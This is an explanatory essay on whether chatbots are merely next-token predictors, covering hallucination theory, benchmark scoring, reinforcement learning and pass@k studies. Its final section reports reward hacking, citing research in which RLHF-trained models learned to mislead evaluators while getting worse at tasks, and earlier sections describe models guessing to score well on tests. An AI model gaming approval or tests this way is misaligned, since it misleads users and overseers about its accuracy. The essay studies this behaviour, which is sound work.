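The researchers then tried two changes. In one, they replaced the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the network had to predict several tokens ahead using only the puzzle. This was usually too hard for the networks to fit even the training puzzles. But on some of the easier puzzles, they learned a method that also worked on new ones. GPT-2 got the later steps right earlier in training than the first one, which suggests that it had learned to work backwards from the goal.

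The other change was to train the network, still on next-token prediction, to write the path in reverse, from goal to start. Even small networks trained from scratch could then learn the task. They still wrote one token at a time, so token-by-token output can't have been the obstacle. A model that wrote out the path backwards in notes before answering would have the same advantage. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their training data included no such notes.

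It is unclear how often ordinary text creates this problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories do, though they didn't test this. An author may decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but a network given both can learn to predict the resolution without learning to plan the story. Haiku's couplets suggest that a network can sometimes learn to plan from next-token training, perhaps because a coming rhyme affects several words of the line.

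### Why a base model invents birthdays

The failure people complain about most is hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

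Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training leads to some errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Pre-training fits a base model to its text, so the model produces statements of each kind about as often as the text contains them.
2. Any such model can also serve as a judge of whether a statement is valid. We simply accept the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability.
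3. If this judge is often wrong, the model must also produce many false statements.
4. Some facts follow no pattern. If a person's birthday isn't in the text, no judge can tell the true date from a false one.
5. So the model will produce false birthdays for such people.

The third step is a theorem. Suppose the judge faces a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of false ones, then

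$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{judge's error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies.

If the model has no information about a person and so gives 365 dates equal probability, each date has a probability of 1/365. This is just below the theorem's cut-off of $1/|E|$, which is 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about the false dates and wrong about the true one, an error rate of 1/2 on the mixture. Here $\delta$ is zero, so the rate of false statements must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

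*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the argument that appeared in Nature, uses an old statistical result to estimate how often such people come up. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

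This theory applies to any model that fits the overall distribution of text, including one that produced whole documents at once, so the failures it explains don't depend on writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues think that, statistically, calling a language model autocomplete is no more significant than observing that people also speak one word at a time. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that fails to match the text. For example, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never say anything false, but it would be terrible at predicting text.

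Language models also make errors on questions whose answers follow a pattern. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "two" or "three" in each of ten separate attempts, but the correct answer is one. Counting letters follows a simple rule, so the network hadn't learned a good enough method.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely should be correct. Next-token training encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

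Kalai and colleagues reproduce two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On average, the two differed by less than one percentage point in the base model and by about seven points after post-training. So the base model's probabilities were a good guide to when it was likely to be wrong, and post-training made them less reliable. This is one model from more than three years ago, and other kinds of post-training could have a different effect.

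A calibrated model can still invent a birthday. If it gives all 365 dates a similar probability, those probabilities correctly show that it doesn't have the information. But sampling picks one date and discards the probabilities, so the reader sees only "15 June", written as fluently as a date with a probability of 0.99.

### What tests reward

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues think this often doesn't happen because most of the tests developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else.

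Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. The first model responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about ten more right and scores about 70, but makes about 30 false statements. If graders deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60, and the second would score about 40.

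More generally, if a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering gains $p - k(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three, only if it is more than 75% sure.

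Kalai and colleagues don't expect a few extra tests for hallucination to help much while the most prominent tests still reward guessing, so they want the scoring of existing tests to change. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests models, made a similar argument about incentives when it introduced its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of its overall ranking in which accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's score, and avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't know counts for another 5%.

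### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and models must answer them without searching the web. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

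The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures show roughly how each model would do on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
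| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

A higher rate does not always mean more mistakes. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but makes fewer mistakes, because it has fewer questions left to get wrong. Argon makes very few mistakes, but it gets 17 fewer questions right than Opus does. Argon still comes out ahead of Opus if a wrong answer does a little more harm than a right one does good.

All these models began with next-token training, so that alone can't explain why one has a rate of 4% and another 59%. Different post-training is the obvious explanation, but the models also differ in size, design and training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Ability doesn't explain the differences either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

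The rate can fall without a loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. By contrast, in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used an older set of questions, Google's Argon had the lowest rate of any leading model but was five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

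Argon's results also count against the idea that a model is right only by chance. When Argon gave a definite answer, it was right about 96% of the time. If it had declined questions at random, it would presumably have got about 96% of those right too if it had answered them, which is hard to believe when even the most accurate model gets only 79% of the whole test right. So Argon's refusals must depend on something connected with whether it has the answer, though that could be a shallow cue, such as how rare a name is. Still, a student who left the hard questions blank and got nearly all the rest right would have some idea of what they knew.

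The numbers depend heavily on how people measure them. Argon's rate was 15% on the older questions and 4% on the current ones. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis are clearly measuring different things. Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement first gave the rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%.

The formula for Artificial Analysis's rate counts every wrong answer, whatever caused it, although the company describes the rate as a tendency to guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an incorrect answer need not come from random guessing, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If every book gets a mountain's height wrong, for example, the model will be confident in its wrong answer, and telling it to answer only when it is sure won't help.

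## Are today's chatbots and agents still next-token predictors?

Chatbots and agents are still next-token predictors in the sense that they write one token at a time, as a base model does. (An agent is a language model whose output can also operate tools, such as a file editor or a web browser.) But "predictor" also suggests that the model's probabilities are forecasts of what some text will contain, and after post-training they no longer are.

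### Example answers and human ratings

Post-training often begins with example answers to users' requests. The form of the loss stays the same, so the model is still learning to predict text, but the text is now what a good assistant would write. The amount of text can be tiny compared with pre-training. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* (Dalvi, 2025) reports that FLAN, an early model of this kind, had about 250 million tokens of such training after 2.49 trillion tokens of pre-training, or roughly one for every 10,000.

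The next stage uses people's preferences. The model writes several answers to each request, people rank them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. For a request $q$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less popular one $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

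The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point below.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model's weights to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(q,y)-\beta \ln\frac{p(y\mid q)}{p_0(y\mid q)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{pre-training text})\big]$$

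Here $p_0$ is the model as it was before this stage. The term with $\beta$ penalizes drifting too far from it, and the term with $\gamma$ is ordinary next-token prediction. Prediction is therefore still part of the objective in this recipe, which OpenAI published in 2022. But Dalvi points out that the first term, the score for the whole answer, is fundamentally different from next-token prediction.

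### Rewards for right answers

For some tasks, a program can replace the human raters. It might compare a number with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective for this kind of reinforcement learning as an expected reward. Here it is on the right, with the next-token loss on the left:

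$$L=-\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\qquad\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,y)\big]$$

In the loss, $x_t$ is a token that was already in the text. The reward formula contains no such token. The model writes the whole answer $y$ itself, and the checker returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at adding 36 and 59. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that gives each attempt a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In this example, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5.

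| Attempt | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| "36 + 60 is 96, so the answer is 95" | 1 | +1 |
| "Thirty and fifty make 80, and 15 more is 95" | 1 | +1 |
| "The answer is 85" | 0 | −1 |
| "It comes to 98" | 0 | −1 |

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first two attempts and lowers the probability of those in the others. The first two attempts start with different tokens, and neither is the "correct" first token.

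Raising the probability of a successful attempt is the same calculation as next-token training on a text the model wrote itself, so someone could argue that the model is still a next-token predictor. But the checker's verdict now determines which texts the model learns from, and the negative weights have no counterpart in pre-training.

The two objectives also have different best solutions. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question online get it right, and the other 40% all make the same mistake. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so sampling from a perfect predictor produces the mistake four times in ten. The expected reward is the probability of the right answer, so it is highest when that probability is 1. After enough training of this kind, a probability of 0.95 is only how often the model will continue the text in a particular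 way, not a forecast that 95% of writers would. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, Boris the Brave concludes that after reinforcement learning there is no meaningful sense in which a model is trying to predict any specific token.

### Does post-training only shift the probabilities?

Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument shows how post-training changes what a user gets from a model. Piper ran the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented history. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", the model produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried a question among some old documents. A modern chatbot responded to the same request with a clumsy poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

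Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of today's models comes from the work done after pre-training. Piper's comparison of GPT-2 with modern chatbots is too weak to support this. The chatbots also have far more weights and far more training text, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to post-training. Piper admits that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. Yue and colleagues tested much stronger base models on hard mathematics problems, without showing them any example answers. The models' output was often badly formatted or made no sense, but over many attempts it also included correct solutions.

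Piper also points out that chatbots can write deliberately surprising text on request. Something that only produces likely text could still do this, because a surprising sentence is quite likely to follow a request for one. A good base model could therefore do it too.

The usual reply to Piper is that post-training merely shifts the probabilities of a base model. In one sense this is trivially true, because any change to a language model's weights does that. The softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the base model already gives some probability to every possible text, including every proof that anyone will ever write. The reply is informative only if it means that the base model already produces good answers often enough to find them in a practical number of attempts. Researchers have tested whether this is true.

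One reader of Boris the Brave's post defends the label "next-token predictor" more modestly. The reader thinks people who use it know about reinforcement learning, but believe that many of the models' shortcomings come from the large role of pre-training, such as skills that depend heavily on what text was available. That fits the results on rare ciphers and reversed facts quite well, but it is a claim about where the weaknesses come from and doesn't imply that the models are merely guessing.

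### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 roughly measures which problems it can solve at all.

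"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared several base models, including ones with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions that had received reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

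Some of these successes could have been luck. The answer to a problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include it 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the models' reasoning for the hardest problems solved. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

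Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as people were then using it, made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. This supports the reply to Piper, but it makes it harder to also claim that base models merely guess, because those models had written valid solutions to competition problems without any reward for being right. Some of those solutions may have been memorised. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts, with no way to tell which attempt was right, also isn't much use to someone who needs an answer.

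### Later evidence

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing of the curves in a single training run. Reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one passed a statistical test for a real crossing, and only narrowly. None passed once Yang corrected for the number of tests. The evidence for crossings was therefore weaker than the graphs suggested, though the curves may still cross.

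The results also depended on the length limit for answers. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's answers and 12% of its trained version's. For this pair, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with the main training set. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, but two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. In Yang's own training runs, all four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained on example answers stayed ahead throughout.

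The effect is real for some small models, but reinforcement learning doesn't uniformly sharpen whatever the base model already did. In Yang's example, a base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, and the loss at high numbers of attempts came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

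### Can reinforcement learning teach something new?

Cai and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning has trouble with problems that a model never solves. If all four attempts at a sum are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. The weight given to each attempt is therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem, however many times it fails.

They got around this by giving models a few worked solutions from a teacher model, for problems at the edge of their ability, before each round of reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that post-training as a whole can extend what a model can do. But the new problem-solving methods may have come from the teacher, so the result isn't evidence that rewards alone can extend a model's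 abilities.

Better evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu (2026) discusses in *Primitives and Paths*. Yuan's team taught models to apply individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld combinations such as $f(g(x))$. The models then learned to combine functions through reinforcement learning and could use this skill in new settings.

Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on the base model. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it can carry out every step but rarely puts the steps together, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it can't carry out the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every step still failed to improve because they never produced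 a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start improving.

It can also be hard to say whether an ability is new or just more reliable. Suppose a solution takes 200 steps, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct mistakes. It would succeed about seven times in ten billion attempts. If training raised the success rate of each step to 99.9%, it would succeed 82% of the time. The model could learn that reliability on short problems, which it already sometimes solves. In practice, the base model could never have produced the long solution, even though the training could be described as shifting the probabilities of existing steps.

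The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading ones, so the results may be weak evidence of what the largest companies can achieve with far more training.

### A proof that a computer checked

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". Trying every setting of $n$ switches takes up to $2^n$ tries, which is about a million for 20 switches and doubles with every switch you add.

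In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is some number $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Anthropic has counted more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

Both companies' models found an algorithm that takes time

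$$2^{O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ however small $c$ is, which refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every setting unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

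*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

Guessing many times and letting a checker sort through the attempts can't fully explain how the model found the proof. If the model had used all 14 million tokens on complete proofs of only 1,000 tokens each, it would have made 14,000 attempts. Picking the right one is equivalent to making about 14 yes-or-no decisions correctly, since $2^{14}$ is roughly 16,000. A proof like this involves far more decisions, and search can't explain how the model got the rest right. Checking each step along the way would help more, but the model would still have to come up with steps worth checking. Much of what it needed presumably came from human mathematics,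 and the paper cites 92 earlier works.

Both companies wrote versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. Lean can't confirm that the theorem in the file is the one in the paper, so someone has to read the statement to check. Szeider read OpenAI's and found that it correctly states the result, with a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Novaknown reports that both Lean versions measured time on a theoretical model of a computer, and that Carlos Toledo later published checks, written with Claude, to connect this to an ordinary one.

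People also contributed by finding simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A simpler proof helps people see why the result is true, which checking a proof in Lean doesn't do.

Once a checker accepts a proof, how it was found has no bearing on whether it is correct. People usually say "the model guessed" to warn that an answer may be wrong, and that warning doesn't apply to a checked proof. The phrase could still describe how the model found the proof, but the arithmetic above makes it hard to believe that the model found it without grounds.

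The result is also hard to explain if models only reproduce what their training text makes likely. A model that had absorbed the field's usual assumptions would have kept treating the hypothesis as true. However, the proof isn't evidence about what next-token training can do by itself, because the models that found it presumably had a lot of post-training.

### Can a predictor have aims?

The conclusion that language models can't have aims follows only if training never produces a mechanism that selects outputs because of what they will lead to.

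Pre-training doesn't directly reward a network for choosing tokens for their consequences, because the training text stays the same whatever the network predicts. In reinforcement learning, each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it has to continue, and the reward depends on how the whole attempt turns out. A model can therefore get more reward by starting with a step that leads to a solution, even if most people would start differently.

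In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this steering. Their example is a chatbot that has started to tell a dirty joke. It may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but it will often steer towards a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

One objection is that the chatbot is still just producing text, and that training may only have made swear words less likely. The example doesn't rule this out. If the chatbot only replaced the last word, it wouldn't need to represent the outcome. Changing the middle of the joke so that a clean punchline would work would be better evidence of steering. Haiku did something like this in its couplets, where an internal representation of "rabbit" influenced the words leading up to it. But "rabbit" was only a few words ahead, and ending a line with it is a modest aim.

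Text can have effects, as an instruction to a bank does, so the fact that a model outputs text doesn't settle the question. Piper told Claude that a video game it was modifying had crashed and that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop. Claude found the most recent screenshot, read the error message and fixed the problem. It did this by producing tokens, some of which a program carried out as commands.

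This behaviour looks purposeful, but the model might instead be following a learned routine of reading the error, finding the faulty line and changing it. Researchers could test this by making the usual fix impossible and seeing whether the model reaches the same result another way. Even if it does, they would still want to examine its activations to find out whether it represents that result and uses the representation to choose its actions.

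Yudkowsky and Soares think that even pure prediction would eventually lead to steering, because a network that predicts a complicated world would have to direct its own attention to the most relevant parts of the problem. Boris the Brave's comparison with a spy suggests another way this could happen. A spy who wants to drive like everyone else can't just copy how often people turn left. Most drivers are going somewhere, so the spy has to choose turns that fit a destination. Similarly, a model that predicts what people write may have to represent their aims. But it could represent those aims without having them, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's aims without sharing them.

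We can't conclude that a chatbot has no aims just because it outputs tokens or because its training began with next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their results, which makes a model more likely to develop a mechanism that selects outputs for their expected results. Whether a particular model has such a mechanism depends on what it learned.

### When "trained to be helpful" is misleading

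Piper suggests that chatbots are more accurately described as machines that interpret text and identify the response their creators will approve of most. This description is more accurate about the training, but it also infers what a model does from what its training rewarded. People make the same mistake when they say that a model trained to predict is merely predicting.

Training on human preferences rewards the answers that raters approve of, though developers often describe it as training models to be helpful. Suppose raters approve of 60% of correct answers, because some are hard to follow, and 80% of wrong answers that are well written and confident. A model would then get more reward by learning to write convincing wrong answers than by learning to answer correctly.

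In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions and write code. According to Dalvi's summary, evaluators liked the outputs more and more, although the models got worse at the tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking. Someone told only that the models were "trained to be helpful" would have expected them to improve.

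Automatic checkers avoid the problem of easily impressed raters, but they can only reward what they test. Even an accurate checker doesn't guarantee that a model learns to answer correctly. Yang studied the small group of problems that models could no longer solve after reinforcement learning. The training had rewarded correct answers, yet on these problems the models kept giving the same wrong one. They still got most of these problems wrong when Yang gave them up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from.
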